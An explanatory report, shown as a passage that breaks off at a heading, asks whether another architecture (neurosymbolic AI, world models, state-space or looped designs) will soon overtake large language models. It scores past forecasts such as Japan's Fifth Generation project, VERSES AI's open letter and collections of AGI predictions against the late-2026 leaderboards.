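# Will another architecture overtake large language models soon? The record of short-horizon predictions

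## What would count as another architecture overtaking language models?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained mainly to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to follow instructions and to reason. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. A model's architecture is the set of operations it applies to its input and the way they connect. Nearly all LLMs have used the transformer, an architecture Google researchers published in 2017. LLMs have been the leading approach to AI since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and throughout that time researchers, founders and commentators have predicted that another architecture would soon overtake them.

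Scoring those predictions takes some care because people use "architecture" to mean a model's structure, the way a company trains it or the whole product around it, and "overtake" to mean at least four different events.

### How a language model works

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, often thousands long, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, and a modern one probably has around 100 layers, according to *The Specter Of Neuralese*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay on how models reason.

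Each transformer layer has two main parts. One is attention, by which each position in the text draws on every other position (or every earlier one, in a model that writes from left to right). The other is a smaller network that works on each position separately. To carry out attention, the layer computes three further lists for each token: a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that token i gives to token j is

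exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

where d is the length of a key. The output at i is the average of the values under those weights. In "the suitcase would not close because it was too full", the position of "it" can take much of its new content from "suitcase". Every token needs a comparison with every other, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. Several of the rival designs began as attempts to escape that cost.

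The model's final layer produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs all the layers again to produce the next.

The model's parameters are the numbers that govern all this, and large models have hundreds of billions of them. The developer sets them by training the model. In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text. At each token it receives a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.69 if p is 0.5 and 4.6 if p is 0.01. A procedure called gradient descent adjusts the parameters a little at a time to reduce the average penalty.

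Further training makes this text predictor useful. People, and increasingly other AI models, rate its answers, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favour the better-rated ones. The developer then uses reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, in which the model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task, a program checks the result, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Models trained this way write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. According to Astral Codex Ten, this helps because one pass through the stack allows only a fixed amount of processing, and a model that writes down a partial result and runs again on it can go further. When training ends, the developer freezes the parameters, as the AI newsletter Transformer explains in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, so the finished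 model does not keep learning from use.

Last, the developer wraps the model in ordinary software called a harness. When a model operates a computer, the harness sends it a screenshot, the model outputs a mouse click or some keystrokes, and the harness carries them out and sends a new screenshot. This loop runs until the task succeeds or fails, according to Sebastian Raschka, who writes a newsletter on LLM design.

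### Architecture, training method and system

The transformer is an architecture, while next-token prediction and reinforcement learning are training methods. A system consists of a model, its harness, its tools and any program that checks its answers.

Any of these can change while the others stay the same. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it had made by training its existing V3 model further with reinforcement learning. R1 has the same architecture as V3 but was much better at mathematics. The industry's move to this kind of training roughly coincided with faster progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best score on its index of model capabilities rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The timing alone does not prove that the training caused the speedup, but the cause was probably something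 other than a new architecture.

In October 2026 a small Lithuanian firm tried the opposite experiment, changing a finished model's wiring but not its parameters. It ran a few of the middle layers of Qwen3.8-27B two or three times per token instead of once, with no retraining. Digisensus reported in *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models* that no setting improved the model's accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test beyond noise, and several made it worse. This was one firm's test, with the chain of thought switched off, so it is weak evidence about models designed to loop from the start. Raschka reports that the developers of one such model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, got better results by training the looped design from scratch than by converting an existing transformer. Wiring and training seem to depend on each other, which is one reason it is hard to tell which of them makes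 a model good.

### The rival families

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules, programs or search. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* cites AlphaGo, in which a neural network picks out promising moves for a search through the game tree, and a method in which an LLM translates a question into Python code and an ordinary interpreter runs it. Neurosymbolic proposals are mostly about whole systems, and the neural part can be a transformer.

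A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment changes, including in response to actions. The best-known proposal, from Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which predicts abstract representations instead of raw words or pixels. JEPA would change both the training target and the network's structure.

State-space models carry forward a fixed-size running summary instead of attending to all earlier text, so the compute they need grows only in proportion to the text's length. Hybrid models combine attention layers with state-space layers or one of several related kinds. Hybrids are already in use. Digisensus notes that 48 of the 64 layers in Qwen3.8-27B keep a running summary like this.

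Small recurrent reasoners, some with only millions of parameters, repeatedly apply the same few layers to their internal state before they answer, in the hope that repetition can substitute for size. Huginn, a larger related system, is itself a language model. The Decoder's *Huginn* reported in early 2025 that the model's central block ran between one and 64 times per pass during training.

Cognitive architectures have separate modules for memory, goals, perception and the choice of action, based on a theory of the human mind. Soar and ACT-R, both decades old, are the classic examples. Here, "architecture" has an older and broader meaning, closer to the plan of a whole system.

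The competing families could displace the transformer, which is defined by its wiring, or the LLM, which is defined by how developers train it, or both. If a state-space model trained on next-token prediction took the lead next year, it would displace the transformer but would still be a language model. If the winner were an LLM that hands its logic to a symbolic program, both the transformer and the LLM would survive inside a larger system, and advocates of neurosymbolic AI could fairly claim the result too. A JEPA-style model that never predicted tokens would displace both. Reinforcement learning from trial and error, with no human text to start from, is a separate bet on a training method. *Transformer* treats it as separable from world models.

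### Four meanings of "overtake"

In the most demanding everyday sense, to overtake language models is to do better than the frontier models of the same date across a broad range of tasks. "Overtake" has that sense from here on unless otherwise stated. The date matters because the lead changes often. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for roughly a year after March 2023, but Epoch AI finds that no later model has held the lead for much more than three months. A newcomer that needs eighteen months to match today's leading model will then have a different one to beat.

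Overtaking could instead mean that another architecture becomes the central component of most deployed systems. That would depend on markets as much as on ability, since a design that is only adequate might spread because it is cheap. The answer would also depend on whether one counts products, users or computers.

A new architecture could also be cheaper than LLMs, or better for the money, at one task. LLMs often beat one another this way. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for one benchmark of professional work, where its GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. In the same week, the blogger Zvi's *AI #195* put Astra level with Fable on one broad index and three points behind on another. Nobody took the cost figure to mean that one kind of AI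 had replaced another. People are much quicker to draw that conclusion when the cheaper model has an unfamiliar design.

Finally, a design might be the first to reach human-level generality. This sense has the most at stake and the least agreement on how to judge it. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes the company has reached artificial general intelligence, but leaves users to decide whether the model meets the definition. Two months later Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including a newer Astra, on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. If Brockman is right, LLMs got there first, but if the employee standard is the right one, another architecture still could.

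Suppose that in 2027 a start-up releases a small recurrent network that plans delivery routes better than any frontier model, at a thousandth of the price, and every courier firm buys it. The network cannot write a letter or fix a program. Its makers could truthfully announce that a new architecture outperforms the leading LLMs, and anyone who had predicted a cheaper design for one task would be right. But the network would not have overtaken LLMs in the broad sense, because it could not attempt most of the tests. Nor would it be the core of most deployed AI, or generally intelligent by any definition. If two people had bet on "small brain-inspired networks beating LLMs by 2027" with no further terms, both could claim to have won.

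### The mark to beat in December 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, holds the record at 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. The previous best was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November and roughly tied with Fable 5.2. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

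The score to beat rises quickly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a frontier model when it came out in November 2025, scored about 154, so a rival designed that month to beat it would now be some 20 points short. The scale also shifts slightly. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra 166, three points below its November figure, which suggests that Epoch revises old scores as new results come in. A forecast that uses a fixed number needs to specify which edition of the index it refers to.

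Other broad rankings put the leaders in a different order. Fable 5.2 came top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in November with 65, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. Rankings also shift when the tests are revised. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a Turkish news report, describes how Artificial Analysis revised its index twice in a week in September, and a five-point lead for Fable 5.1 over GPT-6 Astra became a tie although neither model had changed. All of these leaders are LLMs, so the changes in order have no bearing on architecture, but they show that a small margin could come from the choice of test alone. A two-point lead for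 a rival architecture on one index would therefore be weak evidence that it had overtaken LLMs.

Advocates of world models can fairly object to this yardstick, because Epoch describes the ECI as a measure of language model capability, and a network that controls a robot arm would have no score on it. But a wider test might not help their case. According to Raschka, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle benchmark that tests whether a system can infer new rules, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. On RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, ahead of most systems built specifically to control robots, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

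### What the laboratories disclose

Outsiders cannot fully check whether the leading models are still ordinary transformers. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Two days before the launch, the news site The Information reported that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its intermediate results through the same layers more than once. Raschka thinks this is highly likely but stresses that OpenAI has not confirmed it. The closest thing to an official statement is a remark by OpenAI's chief scientist that the depth of computation in its current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That would fit either running the same layers twice or having twice as many layers. Raschka also suspects that Astra's strength comes mainly from better training recipes and data, and that looping,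 if Astra uses it, helps only a little.

Makers of open-weight models reveal far more, because anyone who downloads a model also gets its design. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling 2 Mini in November 2026, and *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes it layer by layer. It has 24 layers in four blocks of six. The first and last blocks run once and the middle two run three times. The model uses only 3.4 billion of its 26.4 billion parameters for any one token (5.4 billion counting the repeats). But the models that can be inspected in this much detail are mostly not the leading ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) scores Inkling 2 Mini at 20 on the index where Fable 5.2 has 65.

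This makes predictions harder to score, because a new architecture could take the lead without anyone outside the company knowing, and a rumour about a modest change could be mistaken for news of a new architecture. Raschka calls looping an "architectural tweak", and that seems right, because the layers are still transformer layers and attention still moves information between positions. A looped transformer that took the lead would therefore not count as a new architecture. A hybrid in which three quarters of the layers have dropped ordinary attention is harder to classify. Anyone betting on a successor should settle in advance how much has to change, and what happens to the bet if the winning laboratory never publishes its design.

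## What became of earlier projects that promised general intelligence by a set date?

Researchers have made grand claims for new designs since the 1950s, but hardly any came with both a date and a test. The best-documented exception is Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had numerical targets and a ten-year schedule. Most of the others are hard to score mainly because it is unclear what they promised.

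### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1979 the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit body founded with government and industry support, set up a committee to work out what computers the 1990s would need. In JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981), the committee proposed a new generation of machines built around logical inference instead of arithmetic. JIPDEC wrote that the machines' intelligence would approach a human being's, and it planned to complete prototypes in 1990. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the project in 1982 and, together with private companies, founded an institute, ICOT, to run it.

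The central target was speed, which JIPDEC measured in logical inferences per second (LIPS). One inference is one step of a syllogism, such as concluding "this is a mammal" from "all whales are mammals" and "this is a whale". Computers at the time performed between 10,000 and 100,000 LIPS. JIPDEC wanted 100 million to 1 billion, which was at least a thousand times faster.

It also set targets for what the machines would do. A translation system was to handle 100,000 words and translate 90% of a text correctly, leaving the rest to human editors, at no more than 30% of the cost of human translation. A speech typewriter was to handle 10,000 words and correct its own errors. A question-answering system was to use at least 5,000 words and 10,000 rules.

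By the standards of AI forecasting, these are good though imperfect resolution criteria, meaning tests fixed in advance that decide whether a prediction came true. The 90% figure means little until someone chooses the texts and the judges, and the list had no number for its boldest part, near-human intelligence.

The method was logic programming. In Prolog, the language the project started from, a programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer searches for a way to satisfy them. Fuchi (1987), in *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems*, gave an example from grammar. (Kazuhiro Fuchi directed the project.) The rule that a sentence consists of a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase becomes, slightly simplified,

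s(S0, S2) :- np(S0, S1), vp(S1, S2)

In words, the text from point S0 to point S2 is a sentence if the part up to some point S1 is a noun phrase and the rest is a verb phrase. Given "the old man the boats", Prolog might first try "the old man" as the noun phrase, fail to parse "the boats" as a verb phrase, then go back and try "the old" instead. The sentence now parses, because "man the boats" is a verb phrase. The grammar itself runs as a program, so nobody had to write a separate parser. Fuchi thought this made logic programming a natural fit for language.

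Fuchi also reported that an earlier parser took 112.5 seconds on one sentence of about twenty words, while a newer one took 1.75 seconds. Fuchi took this sixty-fold speedup as evidence of practical value. But the test covered only grammar, and the parser found five grammatical readings of the sentence. Choosing between them requires knowing what the words mean and what the writer was probably talking about, which is most of the difficulty in translation.

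Another drawback of Prolog was that it tries its options one after another, while the planned prototype was to have about a thousand processors working at once. Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's researchers, called this a serious problem in an account reprinted in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993). ICOT's solution was a new language, Guarded Horn Clauses, in which each rule begins with a condition called a guard. Once a guard succeeds, the program commits to that rule and drops the alternatives, so the processors do not have to keep track of choices they might later undo. Furukawa considered this the most important achievement behind the project's success. But going back to try another option was what made Prolog so convenient for grammar, and programmers who wanted that now had to write it themselves.

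ICOT did build the machines. According to JIPDEC's *Japan Computer Quarterly* (1993), its first workstation ran at about 35,000 LIPS, above its target, and the next at 330,000. In *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, an outside assessment, Tärnlund reported that the parallel machines reached about 100 million LIPS by 1992. Tärnlund called the results brilliant but added that these LIPS "may not quite be the original LIPS". The work took eleven years instead of ten and cost about 54 billion yen, or roughly $330 million at the exchange rates JIPDEC used for each year.

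So the project reached the bottom of its main target range about two years late, perhaps measured in a slightly different unit. That is a respectable result for a ten-year forecast about hardware that nobody had yet designed.

The target of 90% accuracy in translation fared worse, because ICOT stopped aiming for it. Fuchi told Creative Computing (1984) that ICOT was working on translation between Japanese and English. Three years later Fuchi wrote that the project "does not directly include machine translation", but that translation was a very likely future use of the technology. A scorer who looked only at the project's final list of goals would not know the target had existed.

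Fuchi also made a prediction about architecture in the broad sense, covering both hardware and software. He wrote in 1987 that ICOT's researchers expected the inference machine to replace general-purpose computers, but it did not. When the project closed in March 1993, much of its software still needed ICOT's own hardware to run. The ministry then funded a two-year follow-on project, and a large part of the work was moving that software to ordinary Unix computers.

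Another outside evaluator, Clark (1992), anticipated this in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*. Clark expected the project's lasting legacy to be its software, asked whether ICOT had needed to build five different parallel machines, and suggested comparing them with standard hardware. Clark was unlikely to be biased against the project, since ICOT had drawn on Clark's earlier work when it designed its programming language.

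Whether the project failed depends partly on which document it is judged against. Tärnlund explicitly chose to judge it by Fuchi's research plan and leave aside the wider vision. A JIPDEC director wrote that it had met its objectives "to a certain extent". Tokyo College's *The Next Generation Computer* observes that histories written from an American perspective tend to treat the project as a puzzling failure, and that American visitors at the time did not find their own research goals reflected in ICOT's work. That is a fair defence of the research, but ICOT also forecast that inference machines would replace ordinary computers, and that forecast was wrong.

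Fuchi also recommended watching Cyc, an American project led by Doug Lenat to build an electronic encyclopedia of common sense. People would write down, rule by rule, facts that usually go unsaid, such as that a person cannot be in two cities at once, so that a program could use them. Fuchi hoped Cyc would help translation systems choose the sensible reading of a sentence, but he gave no date, so his hope cannot be scored as a right or wrong prediction.

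### Promises without a date

The perceptron has the same problem, and its history is a warning against marking such claims too early. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed it in the late 1950s as a simple brain-inspired learner. In its basic form it multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results, and answers yes if the total passes a threshold. After a mistake it changes each weight by

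Δwᵢ = η (t − y) xᵢ

where t is the right answer (1 or 0), y is the answer it gave, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Nobody writes any rules, because the weights come from experience.

*Transformer* recounts that the New York Times described the perceptron as the embryo of a computer that would one day walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. By 1971 most of the field had switched to hand-coded rules, and anyone judging the prediction then would have called it a failure. But *Transformer* describes today's LLMs as "perceptrons all the way down", and they can talk and write. The Fifth Generation project belonged to the rule-based tradition that dominated in 1971 and has since lost ground to the perceptron's descendants.

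The newspaper's description was still not a good forecast, because "one day" sets no deadline and so could never be proved wrong. Anyone who had bet in 1960 that perceptrons would succeed within ten years would have lost. The case does show that an idea can prove right after every reasonable deadline for it has passed.

A more recent example is VERSES AI, a company that develops AI based on theories from neuroscience. On 19 December 2023 it took out a full-page advertisement in The New York Times addressed to OpenAI's board. *Claiming 'significant breakthrough,' AI company seeks support from OpenAI* (Wright, 2023) reported that day that VERSES wanted to work with OpenAI on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The advertisement's text, *An Open Letter to the Board of Directors at OpenAI*, invoked a clause in OpenAI's charter. Under that clause, OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious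 project with suitable values and start helping it if the project came close to building AGI first.

VERSES's method is active inference, which its chief scientist, the neuroscientist Karl Friston, developed. An active-inference agent keeps a model of how hidden states of the world, s, produce the observations it receives, o. It also keeps a current belief, q, about which hidden state it is in. It then tries to make a quantity called free energy small:

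F = Σₛ q(s) [ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)]

Here p(o, s) is the probability the model gives to state s and observation o occurring together. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that it rained overnight, and a 90% chance that a street will be wet if it rained and 10% if it did not. It then sees a wet street. If it keeps its belief in rain at 20%, F is about 1.86. If it raises that belief to 69%, as Bayes' rule requires, F falls to its minimum of 1.35, so minimizing F amounts to updating beliefs correctly.

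The agent chooses its actions in a related way, favouring those it expects to lead to the observations it prefers or to settle something it is unsure about. Looking at the roof of a parked car is an example of the second kind.

This takes a few lines of arithmetic with one unknown, but thirty yes-or-no unknowns have more than a billion combinations to weigh, and a real street has far more than thirty unknowns. VERSES called this the tractability problem and said it had addressed it with an internal breakthrough. It claimed its agents matched and often surpassed the best deep learning while needing orders of magnitude less data.

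The letter would be hard to score even with full access to VERSES's laboratory, because it gave no date for AGI and did not name the tasks on which the company's agents beat deep learning. VERSES's follow-up article, *The Science and Standards Behind the Breakthrough*, described the company's findings as a more promising path to AGI, but the clause required a project to come close to AGI. OpenAI's charter suggested that a better-than-even chance of success within two years might typically trigger the clause. VERSES claimed nothing so definite, and described itself as still in the early stages.

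Three years later, all the leaders on the broad rankings are LLMs, so active inference has not overtaken them. The letter is not a failed prediction, because VERSES set no deadline and described its approach as complementary to LLMs. But there is little to count in VERSES's favour either, since it could have named a public benchmark and a score in the full page it bought, and did not.

VERSES had a reasonable starting point. It quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had said the previous month that LLMs alone would probably not lead to AGI and that "we need another breakthrough". The industry's later turn to reinforcement learning arguably supports the view that something had to change, but it changed the training method rather than the architecture.

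### Forecasts with short deadlines

Short deadlines are easier to find in lists of predictions than in projects' own documents. Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard*, a website that tracks public forecasts, reports that Ben Goertzel predicted in 2023 that AGI would arrive by 2027. Goertzel leads OpenCog and its successor Hyperon, which combine a shared store of symbolic knowledge with several kinds of learning. The date he predicted has not come yet.

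As Inhumain records it, Goertzel predicted when AGI would arrive but not which design would achieve it, so the forecast may not be about Hyperon overtaking LLMs. If an LLM reached AGI next summer, Goertzel would be right about the date even though Hyperon hadn't got there first. Dates from people with a rival architecture often have this ambiguity, which is worth resolving before crediting anyone with a correct prediction.

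Inhumain lists 16 forecasts about AGI timelines and grades three as wrong, one as partly correct and twelve as pending. The three wrong ones all had horizons of about two years, and none concerned a challenger to LLMs. Two came from Elon Musk, including his April 2024 claim that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. The third is Altman's remark in November 2023 that AGI could arrive by 2025. According to VERSES, Altman said in the same month that another breakthrough was needed. He may have said both, but the list includes only the first, which is a reason to treat second-hand lists with some caution.

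The table below puts the cases together. The Fifth Generation appears three times because its predictions had such different results.

| Case | Design | Promise | Horizon | Test fixed in advance? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, late 1950s | Learned connection weights | A computer that would walk, talk, see, write and be conscious | None ("one day") | No | Out of favour by 1971; its descendants power LLMs |
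| Fifth Generation, 1981 | Logic programming on parallel machines | 100 million to 1 billion LIPS by 1990 | About ten years | Yes | Reached the bottom of the range by 1992 |
| Fifth Generation, 1981 | Same | Translation at 90% accuracy with 100,000 words | About ten years | Partly | ICOT no longer directly pursued it by 1987 |
| Fifth Generation, 1987 | Same | Inference machines replace general-purpose computers | None | No | Did not happen |
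| VERSES, 2023 | Active inference | A more promising path to AGI | None | No | Has not overtaken LLMs; no deadline to miss |
| Goertzel, 2023 (second-hand) | Any | AGI by 2027 | About four years | Not recorded | Open |
| Musk, April 2024 (second-hand) | Any | AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 | One to three years | Partly | Inhumain grades it wrong |
| Musk, November 2024 (second-hand) | Any | AGI by 2026 | One to three years | Not recorded | Open until the end of this month |

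None of these cases combines a specific new architecture with a deadline of one to three years. The Fifth Generation project had a specific design, but its deadline was about a decade away, and the two-year forecasts were about AI in general. These older cases are therefore limited evidence about whether a particular design will beat LLMs within about two years. The closest tests are more recent predictions by Gary Marcus about neurosymbolic AI and Yann LeCun about world models.

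### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

A few cases prove little, so larger collections of predictions are more useful. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) draws on the best-known collection. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the risks of advanced AI, compiled it by searching the literature for predictions made since 1950. They found 257, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

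Armstrong turned each of the 95 predictions into a single year. For a range, he took the midpoint, so "2030 to 2041" became 2035. If someone gave a year with a 50% probability, he used that year. A few people had predicted only AI a little below human level or well above it, and he used their dates unadjusted. This took some judgement, since "within thirty years" could be either a range or an end date.

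The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular theories about them. The data did not support the first, that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them. Of 55 predictions where they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

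The other theory is that human-level AI is always predicted to be about twenty years away. They found some support for this, since 21 of 62 predictions by "experts" and 13 of 33 by "non-experts" fell 16 to 25 years ahead. They concluded that experts did no better than non-experts, and that both groups' predictions looked just like the 15 whose dates had already passed.

The finding about experts, which people still repeat, rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public dataset had no column for who was an expert. It had a column for predictions that relied on "expert authority", which roughly meant an expert's intuition given without further argument, and exactly 62 entries carried that label. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the spreadsheet. Some people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil,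 had therefore counted as experts when they gave only an opinion and as non-experts when they gave reasons.

Armstrong then regrouped the predictors by occupation. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the blog version of Grace's correction, reports the results.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
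| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, people trying to build general intelligence directly were about twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years. They are also the most likely to have a new architecture to propose. They may have known something the others did not, but people who think AGI is near are also more likely to work on it. AI Impacts names this as one of two biases in AI forecasting that are likely to matter much. The other is that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

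The comparison with failed predictions still holds despite the spreadsheet error, but it is weaker than it sounds. It shows that people in 1970 and people in 2010 tended to place AI a similar number of years away. A forecaster who always says "twenty years" will be wrong for decades, but if AI does arrive, one of those predictions will be right. A 2005 prediction that human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away meant between 2021 and 2030, and that period has not ended. If OpenAI's president is right that the company has already reached AGI, some of the dates that looked foolish in 2012 were close.

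None of the 95 dates directly tests a claim about architecture, because a prediction of human-level AI by 2030 would come true whichever architecture achieved it. But the dataset does give a reason to discount the confidence of an advocate who offers a date. The fifty-year gaps between predictions mean that most of these people were badly wrong, no matter who was right.

### Sixty-nine forecasts for the year ahead

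One-year predictions have a better record, at least when someone writes them down properly. Each edition of the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten forecasts for the coming year. The next edition grades them publicly, without changing the original wording. Of the 69 forecasts made between 2018 and 2025 that have since been graded, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. The success rate is 48% if only full hits count, or 57% if each partial hit counts as half.

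The most recent forecasts, from 2025, had the lowest share of full hits. Of the ten, two came true, five partly came true and three missed. Ten forecasts are too few to tell whether AI has become harder to predict. Even with all 69, sampling error means the underlying hit rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 60%.

The forecasters grade their own predictions, and they admit that partial hits deserve some suspicion. They also choose what to predict, which matters at least as much. They could score much higher by predicting that nothing unusual will happen, but they try to pick specific and fairly unlikely events instead. The 48% is therefore the success rate of informed people making moderately bold claims with a one-year deadline, and it is neither good nor bad in itself.

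Their failed predictions were usually right about the direction of change but wrong about the date. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. Their 2023 forecast that someone would spend over a billion dollars on training a single model was also right about the direction but missed its date. They think forecasts like these should count as misses if they don't come true within a year. They are right, because a company that switches to a new architecture in 2027 on a forecaster's advice gains little if that architecture doesn't win until 2031.

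The audit offers only indirect evidence about architectures, since it has no category for them and the closest is research. A July 2026 analysis covered the forecasts made up to 2024. Of the 16 on research, nine were hits, two were partial hits and five were misses. Counting each partial hit as half, that is 63%, against 75% for forecasts about companies and products and 44% for hardware. But "research" can cover anything from a benchmark result to a new type of model. Reaching a specific benchmark score within a year is a much smaller event than a new design beating the best LLMs at most things, and a forecaster who is good at predicting benchmark results may have no particular skill at predicting a change of architecture.

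### The predictions nobody collected

Nobody has made a census of predictions that a new AI architecture would soon take over, so the share that failed is unknown. The cases people remember are a poor sample. A ministry that spends 54 billion yen leaves evaluation reports, and a company that buys a page of The New York Times gets press coverage the same day. But a researcher who correctly told a conference in 1995 that some method would be standard in three years probably left no trace.

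The existing collections also have gaps. Inhumain accepts only public statements by a named person with a checkable claim and a deadline, so a letter like VERSES's, which has no deadline, would not qualify. Most of its forecasts about AI's abilities date from 2022 or later, so nearly all the ones it can grade so far had short horizons, while longer-range and possibly better forecasts are still pending. Its final ranking includes Inhumain itself among the entries with perfect scores, and gives several people 100% accuracy based on one prediction each.

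Sceptics leave fewer quotable statements than enthusiasts. In the early 1970s the AI pioneer Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists, and the replies suggest that most did not expect human-level AI by 2014, which was correct. In Armstrong and Sotala's dataset, the whole survey appears to count as one prediction, the same as a single confident remark to a journalist. Published dates therefore make the field look far more optimistic than it was.

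A list of dated promises can also leave out successes. When Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, they presented it as a better way to translate between languages and set no date by which it would lead to general intelligence. The list would therefore omit the most successful new architecture of the past decade.

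## Has neurosymbolic AI overtaken language models, as its advocates expected?

Neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic methods, has not overtaken language models overall, since LLMs still lead all the general rankings. But LLMs now routinely write and run code, and they often pass their work to a program that checks it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the best-known advocate of neurosymbolic AI, counts this as a victory for his side. Whether he is right depends on how much a system relies on its symbolic parts, which varies a lot between designs.

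### Three ways to join networks and symbols

In the simplest design, an LLM translates a question into a program or a set of logical statements, and ordinary software works out the answer. The weak point is the translation, because the software cannot correct a mistranslated premise. In 2023 Marcus and Doug Lenat, the founder of Cyc, described asking GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object in the capital of France into Cyc's logical language. Scientific American reports that the output looked right at first, but in one of its statements the thing touching the object was the date.

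A network can also guide a solver by narrowing down the options, while the solver does the reasoning. AlphaGo works this way, and so does the robot planner in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Long-Horizon Task Planning Under Complex Logical Constraints* (2026). A network scores each object by how much it matters to the task, and the planner ignores objects with low scores. Suppose a robot in a kitchen with 50 objects could put any one of them on any other. It would have 50 × 49 = 2,450 possible moves at each step, and about 9 × 10¹⁶ possible sequences of five moves. With only four objects, it would have about 250,000 sequences. The network may drop an object the task needs, so the system can also repair its selection or start again.

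A third approach builds the rules into the network itself. This is awkward, because gradient descent works by checking whether a tiny change in the parameters makes the result slightly better, and a rule that is simply true or false gives no such signal. Logic tensor networks get round this by letting statements be partly true. One common way to score "if A, then B" is

truth = 1 − a + ab

where a and b are the network's confidence in A and B. If the network is 90% sure that an object is a bottle but only 20% sure that it is fragile, the rule "bottles are fragile" scores 0.28, and training adjusts the parameters to raise that number. The price is that the network now has a strong preference where the programmer had a rule. Yann LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning, and this kind of compromise shows why someone might think so.

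*NS-VLA* (2026) takes a looser approach with robots. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a network that receives camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. NS-VLA first splits the instruction into a list of basic actions and tracks the current one, which a network turns into movement. On a benchmark of long simulated tasks, it completed 57.9% of the work after the first action, compared with 25.0% and 40.9% for two kinds of ordinary VLA.

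Much of the appeal of neurosymbolic AI is that it can learn from less data. Jiayuan Mao, a researcher who trained at MIT, built a system in which a neural network recognises objects and a symbolic program answers questions about how they relate, such as whether the rubber ball is behind the green cube. Mao told Nature, in the article that Scientific American reprinted, that a pure network would need 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, and that the hybrid reached 92% with 1% of that number.

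### A planning problem, worked through

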